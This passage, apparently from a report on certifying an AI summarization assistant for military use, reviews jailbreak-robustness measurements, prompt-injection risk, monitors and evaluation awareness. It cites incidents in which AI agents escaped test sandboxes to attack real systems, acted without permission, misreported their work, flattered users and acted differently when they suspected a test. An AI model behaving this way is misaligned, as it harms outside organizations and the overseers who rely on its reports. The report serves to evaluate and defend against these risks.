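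OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for known attacks of this kind. When the hostile text came through connected applications, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.649. On stronger attacks that used search and function calls, they scored 0.910 and 0.423. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about 1 in 11 of the stronger attacks worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can train a model to resist attacks they know about, so new ones may work more often. In August OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to discover new attacks. In these tests the attacker controls a single message.

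### The average and the worst case for one model

The rest of the published evidence mostly concerns jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests.

OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's average and worst-case behaviour. For the average, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results. It estimated that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break its rules on harassment. For the worst case, it had AISI attack the model and its safeguards over several rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round, often within hours, and the model seemed just as capable when jailbroken.

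The two results concern different rules, so they aren't directly comparable. But a certifier who knew only that violations were rare in ordinary conversations would have had no reason to expect the second result. Unlike a real attacker, AISI could read the exact policy and the reasoning of the model that screens answers, and it could see at once how the filters had labelled each attempt. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

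OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. To measure how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker, it ran the model on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0%. After further repairs this fell to zero, but that result applies only to that attack.

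### Hours and dollars

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes attacks on two leading systems released six months apart. In each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract forbidden help with biological weapons. Jailbreaking the first system took 10 minutes and relied on a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the second took over 7 hours and required a new attack, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It cautions that getting an answer from a model doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

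The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed to break a model's safeguards at 5 hours for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who works at AISI, also reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are 15 times easier to break. Developers can't repair copies of these models that other people already have.

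A certifier can't infer a model's resistance to attack from its general ability. AISI found that scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition. The effort a company had put into its safeguards seemed to matter much more.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures an attacker's effort in money. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of attack and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

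| System | Attacker | Area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system | AISI expert | Biology | Broken in 10 minutes |
| Unnamed system, six months newer | AISI expert | Biology | Broken in over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI, with extra access | Cyber | Broken in every round, often within hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI toolkit | Several | Not broken; estimated cost above $14,000 |
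| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI toolkit | Several | Broken for under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI toolkit | Several | Broken for $58, or $24 for cyber alone |

GenAI.mil offers products from the makers of all these models except Claude. The government versions may have different safeguards, so the prices may not apply to them, but an enemy could still practise on the public versions.

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the measured effort depends on the attacker. At an assumed $200 an hour, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $4,000, well below FAR.AI's $14,000. AISI's extra access may explain part of the difference, and human skill probably explains some too. FAR.AI calls its own figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

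All these attackers wanted forbidden help with weapons or hacking. None tried to make an assistant leave a weight limit out of a summary, so the headquarters would have to commission that test itself. Such an attack might be easier, because the result looks like an ordinary summary and contains no dangerous content for a filter to detect.

### A certificate stated in effort

AISI's record suggests that no current model would qualify for a certificate that required it to have no jailbreaks. The certifier can instead state how much effort it takes to break the system. Porter and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2020, defining robustness as the computing power or data an adversary needs to build a working attack.

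Safes already have such ratings. The American testing company UL certifies some safes to resist skilled people with specified tools for 15 or 30 minutes. A rating for the assistant would likewise have to specify the attackers, their tools and their access. Suppose five experienced testers work separately for up to 40 hours each. Four of them break the assistant, after 6, 9, 15 and 30 hours, and the fifth never does. The certifier can then estimate the chance of a break for each level of effort:

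- 10 hours: 2 in 5
- 20 hours: 3 in 5
- 40 hours: 4 in 5

Five testers are too few for precise estimates, and a sixth might make the model fail in only an hour. A test in which nobody succeeds has the same weakness as the 3/*n* bound from ordinary sampling, because the result applies only to the kind of attempt the testers made. FAR.AI therefore calls its $14,000 figure "not a certificate of safety".

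A universal jailbreak differs from a safe break-in because once one person has found it, others can use it without repeating the work, whereas every burglar has to cut through the steel again. If the jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14 per person.

The certifier also has to compare the cost of breaking the model with what the likely attacker can afford. A price of $14,000 may discourage someone acting alone, but a foreign intelligence service could easily pay it. Even OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing would cost $700,000 at an assumed dollar an hour, which is less than the price of many guided missiles. A headquarters that expects to face a hostile state should therefore assume that the state can break its assistant, and ask how quickly somebody would notice and repair the damage.

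### The race between exploit and repair

Porter and colleagues recommend comparing the time an adversary needs to develop a new attack with the time defenders need to make it useless. They advise against trying to find and patch every possible attack on a mature system. A patch may not stop similar attacks, and it can make the system worse at its main job.

The adversary's time includes getting hold of the model, or enough of its inputs and outputs, and building an attack that also gets past any monitoring. The defender's time depends on how quickly the developer can release and certify updates. Testers should check whether attacks built for an old version still work on the new one.

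In 2018, a team of professional players of the computer game Dota 2 worked out the strategy of OpenAI's game-playing system during a single game and began to beat it. A retrained system defeated the world champions 2–0 the next year. When OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days, some of the many players who faced it found ways to win consistently, which the two games against the champions had not revealed.

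A simple calculation shows why the comparison matters. Suppose an attacker needs *A* days to find a new attack after the last repair, and defenders need *D* days to notice it, fix it, retest the system and release the update. Over a long period, the share of time during which the attacker has a working attack is:

*D* / (*A* + *D*)

If *A* is 30 days and *D* is 10, the system is open to attack a quarter of the time. If finding an attack takes one day, as AISI's results suggest it might for a skilled team, the share rises to 91%. The formula assumes that the attacker waits for each repair before looking for another attack, so an attacker who keeps several in reserve would have a working one more of the time.

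Certification makes *D* longer, because testers have to check that a repair hasn't damaged the assistant's ordinary work. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest surrounding the model with a separate monitor that defenders can update without changing the certified model. They call the monitor an "immune system" and warn that attackers can learn to evade it too.

Anthropic, a commercial vendor, went through such a repair in June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the American government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. According to The Decoder, the government acted because of a jailbreak. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), saying that the government had given only verbal evidence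 of a narrow jailbreak and that other public models offered the same level of capability.

Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Negotiations with the government may have taken up much of that time, so it doesn't show how long the technical repair took. The Decoder reports that Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests in question, and that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. A new filter on the headquarters assistant might likewise start rejecting reports that mention explosives. So although updating a monitor leaves the model unchanged, testers still have to repeat at least some of their ordinary trials on the whole system.

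### Protection from the rest of the system

Developers reply that attackers have to defeat a whole system, and the model is only one part of it. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers monitor the model's internal activations and pause an answer that looks dangerous. A second model then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI can restrict or ban users who keep trying to get harmful answers, and it reserves the most sensitive abilities for users it has vetted.

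OpenAI argues that serious cyber attacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker has to get past these safeguards again and again. On a deliberately difficult set of cyber examples, its monitoring system caught 80.6%. Suppose a monitor misses each harmful exchange with a probability of 20%, and the attacker needs five. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five get through is:

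0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

But if the monitor misses all five for the same reason, the chance of missing them all is 1 in 5. A universal jailbreak creates this dependence. Some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding weaknesses and developing ways to exploit them, so the layers did not always fail independently.

Closing accounts can help even if the model is no harder to break. If the earlier attacker, who succeeds once in 1,000 independent attempts, has a 2% chance of losing his account after each failure, his chance of succeeding before he loses it is only about 5%. He would need 20 accounts to get back to about 62%, and the vendor might notice that they are linked.

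The model layer is improving as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It says Astra is also more robust on longer tasks. These are the company's own tests, and a refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how long it would take to find a new attack.

Layered safeguards make large-scale misuse harder, but they protect the headquarters less. The enemy doesn't need a long series of successes, because one wrong sentence about a bridge can do the damage. The vendor might ban him while he practises on the public version, but once he has a text that works, he only has to plant it, and he doesn't need an account with the headquarters to do that.

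The headquarters can design its system to limit the damage. If the assistant summarizes each report in a separate session, instructions planted in one report can't alter the summaries of the others. If it has no network connection, planted text can't make it send documents to anyone. And if an officer checks the source before any vehicle moves, the officer may catch a false summary.

Testers who see only inputs and outputs can check some of the vendor's safeguards, but for others they need its cooperation.

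| Safeguard | What testers can check from outside | What the vendor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Effort needed to get past them; harmless requests blocked | Which layer stopped an attack, and whether the others would have |
| Account monitoring | Number of attacks a test account can send before suspension | How staff handle alarms |
| Access limits | Whether an outsider can log in or reach forbidden tools | How well the vendor protects the weights from theft |
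| Repair | Days until a reported attack and its close variants stop working | Attacks that other people have reported |

The Pentagon wants to automate part of this work. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, is seeking a test system that can simulate failing networks and automatically run hostile prompts and attack patterns, Peck reports in *Military Times*. Automated attacks are easy to repeat after every update, but the results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the headquarters should still pay human experts to attack the assistant.

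Those experts will learn more if the vendor lets them see which safeguard stopped each attempt. If an outer filter blocks everything they send, they never find out whether the model behind it would have refused. The assistant might then pass with the filter as its only working safeguard, and nothing else would stop an attack that got past it.

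## Checking that behaviour under test holds in the field

Suppose the assistant makes serious errors in 2% of its test summaries, and none of the hired attackers breaks it within 40 hours. The certifier still needs a reason to expect similar results at the headquarters. The tests may have measured something other than how well the model does the job, or the model may have recognized them as tests and behaved differently. Besides changes in the mix of requests, which make a sample outdated, the headquarters may differ from the test in ways nobody thought of.

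### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI selected 500 programming problems, all based on real faults in public software, for a test called SWE-bench Verified. A model reads a description of the fault and writes a correction, and hidden tests check whether the corrected program works. AI companies widely used the scores to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reporting the scores because reviewers had found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems they audited.

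The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. Problems whose tests reject correct answers are especially likely to end up in that group, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole set. OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, about 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

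In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct program that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

If the 82 flawed problems can't be solved without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them can score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a model that has seen the answers in training has a large advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions from memory.

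Flawed tests lower a score and memorized answers raise it, but a certifier can't assume the two errors cancel out. The headquarters could make similar mistakes. If its answer key says "10 tonnes", a careless checker might reject a summary that correctly says "light vehicles only". Rechecking only the rejected summaries would uncover such mistakes but miss the bad summaries that checkers had accepted, so the headquarters should recheck a random sample of both accepted and rejected summaries.

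### Asking a model what it would do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticize safety tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. Even with a perfect answer key, such a test needs construct validity, meaning that its results must correspond to the property it is meant to measure. For example, psychologists expect people who score as extraverted on a questionnaire to behave that way in everyday life.

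Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model's answers to a questionnaire predict its behaviour as an agent that has tools and can act on its own. In their example, a questionnaire states that a new version will replace the model tomorrow. An agent would have to notice this in one email among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. The questionnaire offers a few possible answers and ends after one reply, while an agent can combine its tools in a great many ways and adjust its plan after every step. The agent's software may also add a memory and planning instructions that change how the model processes the situation.

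Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in conversation but not in agent tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and the question still open, so questionnaires may predict some kinds of behaviour better than others.

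The headquarters can check this itself. If testers ask the assistant whether it would mention a bridge's weight limit, it will almost certainly say yes. They can then give it 200 reports that mention a limit in passing and count how often it leaves the limit out. A check that takes less work is to ask the assistant what it would do in one situation, described in two different wordings. If its answers differ, at least one is wrong.

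### Measuring evaluation awareness

A realistic test can still mislead if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure it is to read the model's chains of thought, the working text that many models write before they answer, and calculate what share mention being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this share rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

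Later models have mentioned being tested more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly higher than for earlier models. The companies used different tests, so their figures don't form a single trend. Not every model fits the pattern, either. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use.

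Such counts are a lower bound, because a model can distinguish tests from real use without writing anything about it. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5's awareness of being tested did not always appear in its reasoning.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a record comes from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models being tested and 333 of models in real use. They showed these to 12 models and asked each model up to five such questions. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. These results don't show whether the question affects a model's ordinary work, when nobody is asking it.

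Researchers with access to a model's internals can use probes instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separated test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. However, the internal difference that a probe detects may not affect the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, therefore argues that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

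Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 to see whether that awareness affects behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the company as reporting modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and little effect on its other tests. Opus 4.6 may therefore be somewhat easier to misuse than its test results suggest. Anthropic also offers the less worrying explanation that the model may recognize misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would do the same in real use.

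Apollo was more cautious about Astra. Because Astra mentioned being tested so often and Apollo had only three days, it concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

### What recognition does to a random sample

A missile's guidance system responds to the target's position and movement, whether the target is a drone on a test range or an enemy aircraft. It doesn't detect whether it is being tested. Engineers can build a narrow system that does, as Volkswagen's did with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. A language model can learn from its training to recognise tests, even if no one designs it to.

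This undermines the argument for random sampling, which assumes that the assistant treats a report in the test as it would treat the same report at the headquarters. Let *r* be the share of cases that the model takes for tests. The failure rate is then:

P(failure) = *r* × P(failure | taken for a test) + (1 − *r*) × P(failure | not taken for a test)

In an invented example, an assistant makes serious errors in 1% of the cases it classifies as tests and 6% of the others. It classifies 90% of test cases as tests, but only 5% of cases in real use. Its failure rate is therefore 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5% in the tests and 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 6% = 5.75% in real use. Running more tests would only give the certifier a more precise estimate of the 1.5%.

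By the same formula, if the assistant took only 5% of the test cases for tests, its failure rate in testing would also be 5.75%. The certifier therefore doesn't have to eliminate the model's suspicion, as long as the model suspects a test about as often, and in the same kinds of cases, in testing as in real use.

Ordinary tests are far from this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

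| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked separately, classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Its reasoning discusses how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Its reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The model classified records as tests mostly because of obvious features, such as exam-style questions. A headquarters that tests its assistant with real reports and ordinary requests would avoid some of these features.

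### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Use in the field can also reveal a failure that no test was designed to detect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

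OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The update did well on sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

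OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had not predicted that this update would be markedly worse, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The user trial involved real people with real requests, but it measured whether they liked the model, and people often like flattery.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. The missile's testers would call this an interaction between factors, and they could detect such interactions because they varied the factors together.

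OpenAI began rolling out the update to ChatGPT's users on a Thursday. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had made clear the problem that the release checks had missed, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

Officers might likewise give a thumbs-up to a fluent summary without noticing that it omits a weight limit. A trial at the headquarters should therefore compare a random sample of summaries with the original reports, as well as asking officers what they think.

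### Evaluations that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes them as trying to complete their assignment. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

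Both companies ran these evaluations to measure how well their models could attack computers, so the ability was no surprise. The evaluations also relied on an untested prediction that the agents would affect only the practice systems, which proved wrong. A certifier therefore needs to check that the barrier around a test works before an agent starts work behind it.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would attack something outside its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. A certifier who had only this result would have predicted that Astra would stay within its limits.

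AISI got a different result with its own simulation, in which the agent seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet use was allowed, Astra took malicious actions against simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled it out, this fell to 2 of 500. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI also found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks of this kind. The two evaluations therefore rank the models in opposite orders, so neither predicts the other's result, even though both concern staying within authorized limits.

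Evaluation awareness makes AISI's result harder to interpret. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they aren't real, the result is much weaker evidence about how it behaves in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits. A model can mistake real use for a test, so a certifier shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought its environment was simulated.

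### A release that testing stopped

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials went well. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which doesn't name the evaluations.

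GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also less likely than its predecessor to leave difficult tasks unfinished, so a test that measured only completed work might have favoured releasing it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting its work.

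Here testing revealed a fault before it could harm customers, which is what a certifier wants. Nobody knows how accurately the tests predicted the rate of such faults in use, because OpenAI cancelled the planned release. But failing a safety test is usually stronger evidence than passing one, because a model that recognizes a test has, if anything, more reason to behave well in it. Li and colleagues point out, however, that some models may behave badly in a test because they expect no real consequences.

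### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked how well a test built from past conversations predicts real use. As in OpenAI's estimate of harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model rewrites replies in past ChatGPT conversations, and the share labelled as bad is the forecast. After the release, they labelled real conversations in the same way and compared the rates. They also searched the rewritten replies for kinds of bad behaviour that nobody was tracking.

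They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. They compared the new method with OpenAI's older one, which used difficult prompts that had caused trouble before and covered only forbidden content. Where the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the new method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time in the forbidden-content categories, compared with 54% for the older method. Across all the tracked categories, the new method was right 84% of the time.

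The forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the new method was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the other 9. Its average score across all 20 categories was no better than that of assuming no change. Such a forecast can give a certifier some information about whether an update has changed anything important, but when a failure rate is stable, the previous rate may be just as good a forecast.

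The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They had more success with GPT-5.1, where this behaviour first appeared. Their method detected it when they applied the method to that release afterwards, so OpenAI could have learned of the behaviour in advance.

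Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the real software perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict new uses.

The method also made tests harder to recognize. On all three measures in the table above, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

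Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change files and contact other systems. For Astra, OpenAI used 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff and had another model imitate the tools' responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A judge that was shown a real and a simulated record and asked to pick the real one chose wrongly 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

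But Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. So openly stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness still might.

OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT exclude business customers and conversations with attached files. That leaves out much of what the headquarters needs to know, because an officer who wants a summary will often attach the report. Outside testers also usually can't see the vendor's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The headquarters has an advantage over most outsiders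 because it has its own reports. It can have a new version summarize last month's reports and compare the error rate with the old version's.

### Trial use before full release

The headquarters can also let a few officers use the new version while the rest keep the old one. This trial includes the real software and time pressure, and any new requests officers think of. If ten officers each use the new version to summarize four reports a night for 30 nights, checkers have 1,200 summaries to compare with the originals. If they find no serious errors, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 400 on their rate.

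Somebody has to be able to stop the trial quickly to limit the damage. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent meant to work offline during training reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but according to Mint, the run continued for roughly two and a half hours. At the headquarters, a truck could reach the bridge in that time. An officer should therefore still check the source before acting on a summary during the trial.

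### The record of forecasts to ask for

A certifier can judge a testing method by how well it predicted earlier versions. For each previous release, the vendor or testing team should provide:

- its forecast failure rates, dated before anyone saw the results from real use;
- the definition of each failure and the marking method, which should be the same before and after release;
- the observed rates and the number of outputs behind them;
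- the previous version's rates, to show whether the forecasts beat the assumption of no change;
- any serious failures in use that no forecast covered;
- how often the model took test cases and real cases for tests.

One way to score a forecast is to divide the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is twice or half the observed rate scores 2. The table gives an invented record for the assistant, whose first version had an observed error rate of 3.0%.

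| Version | Forecast | Observed | Error of the forecast | Error if assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.33 | 1.1 |

If the forecast for version 5 is 2%, the certifier might plan for 4%, since the worst earlier forecast was wrong by a factor of two. But three forecasts are a short record. If the next release is no easier or harder to forecast than the earlier ones, the chance that its error will be larger than all *n* previous errors is:

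1 / (*n* + 1)

That is 1 in 4 after three releases and 1 in 20 after nineteen. Forecasts of 20 kinds of failure in one release don't count as 20 releases, because one fault in the test software can distort them all.

OpenAI's published record is a start, but it has only 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of behaviour in three releases. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were final before Williams and colleagues looked at the real rates used to check them, and even these used an improvement to the method made after the model's release.

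The observed rates also need enough data. With 10 serious errors in 500 summaries, as in the earlier example, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 3.6%, so a forecast of 3% might be right.

The headquarters can't build such a record for rare failures by itself. If a failure happens once in 10,000 summaries, then after a year of use the headquarters could hardly tell a good forecast from one that was wrong by a factor of three. Even a vendor that simulates a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

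## Writing a certificate that the tests can support

No number of trials could show that a language model is fit for every use in a headquarters, because nobody can list all the uses. The certifier can instead narrow the claim until the evidence supports it:

- The model is reliable.
- The assistant summarizes reports reliably.
- Version 4 of the assistant, with fixed instructions and no network connection, reliably summarizes English logistics reports of up to ten pages.
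- When trained night officers use version 4 on such reports, it makes serious errors in fewer than 1% of its summaries.

Testers can check the last claim, because they know which software to run, which reports to sample and what result would prove it wrong. The claim is about a whole system (model, instructions, tools and users), so the same model in another harness would need its own certificate.

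Under this certificate, the headquarters gives up much of what made a general-purpose model attractive. Officers can't ask the assistant to compare two plans, translate a letter or answer a question about a report. The assistant still accepts reports in any wording and layout, an advantage over conventional software, which might find a weight limit only in a fixed place on a form. But this flexibility also makes the assistant's errors hard to predict.

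A narrow certificate fits the Pentagon's principles for AI. According to its February 2025 guidebook, the Pentagon requires its AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses," which an open-ended chat interface hardly has, and to be tested within those uses.

### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook describes task-based certification, in which testers judge whether a system can do a whole task that a mission needs, rather than checking a list of separate requirements. Human operators earn qualifications one at a time in much the same way. The certifier might approve a system for a few tasks at first and add others later, withholding approval for any task without enough evidence. The guidebook covers machines that physically act, so it applies to the headquarters assistant only by analogy.

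For summaries, the method could work like this:

1. Write realistic scenarios, such as routine supply reports, poor scans, and a rush of contradictory reports after an attack.
2. Divide the task into parts: finding the important facts, keeping their qualifications, and pointing out contradictions.
3. Choose a measure for each part and for the whole summary.
4. Set a pass mark. The guidebook suggests human performance as a baseline. If night officers make serious errors in 5 of 500 summaries written by hand, the commander might set the assistant's limit at 1%.
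5. Test the assistant, correct what can be corrected, and test again on new reports.

Scoring the parts separately helps the developer and the officers. If the assistant finds 99% of the important facts but keeps only 95% of their qualifications, officers know to look for a missing "only" or "unless". The Department of Defense warns that realistic scenarios take a lot of work and that judging complex tasks is partly subjective. Two checkers who disagree about which omissions are serious will report different failure rates for the same summaries.

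### A monitor that hands work back

Runtime assurance lets engineers use a model that usually does well but sometimes fails badly. They pair the model with a less capable but more dependable alternative, and a monitor switches to the alternative when the model seems unreliable. For example, new software might fly a test drone until the drone nears the edge of its permitted area, when simple, well-tested software takes over and turns it back.

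The Department of Defense suggests several signs the monitor could use, such as an input or output outside the range seen in training, or a sharp change in the output after a tiny change to the input. At the headquarters, the dependable alternative is an officer. The monitor could be a short program that sends a report to the staff if the report is longer than ten pages, if the summary omits a quantity in the report, or if a sentence about a road or bridge includes "only", "except" or "unless". The last rule would have caught the sentence about the bridge that could carry only light vehicles.

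Suppose testers run the assistant on 3,000 reports and find serious errors in 30 summaries. The monitor sends 450 of the reports to the staff, including 21 of the 30 whose summaries have these errors.

| | Reports | Serious errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without the monitor | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Assistant, reports the monitor lets through | 2,550 | 9 | 0.35% |
| Officers, reports the monitor sends them | 450 | 9 | 2.0% |
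| Assistant, monitor and officers together | 3,000 | 18 | 0.6% |

The third row is easy to forget. These reports are hard, so the officers do worse on them than on ordinary ones, but they still make fewer errors than the assistant, which made 21. If the officers had made 25, the monitor would have made the whole system worse.

The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to check the alternative on the cases it will receive. They must also check that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the switch works, and that the parts don't interact badly. Monitoring done by a person has to work even when that person is tired, overloaded or bored. The headquarters should also check whether officers read summaries less carefully once they know a program has let those summaries through.

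This method suits drones better than summaries. A simple program can check whether a drone has crossed a line, but not whether a summary is faithful to its source. Even for physical systems, the Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define the safety boundary and check it in real time. A monitor for text catches only the kinds of error that someone has thought to describe. If the report had said "heavy trucks should go round by the north road", it would have given the same warning, but the monitor would have missed it because it contains no number and none of the listed words.

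### From evidence to claim

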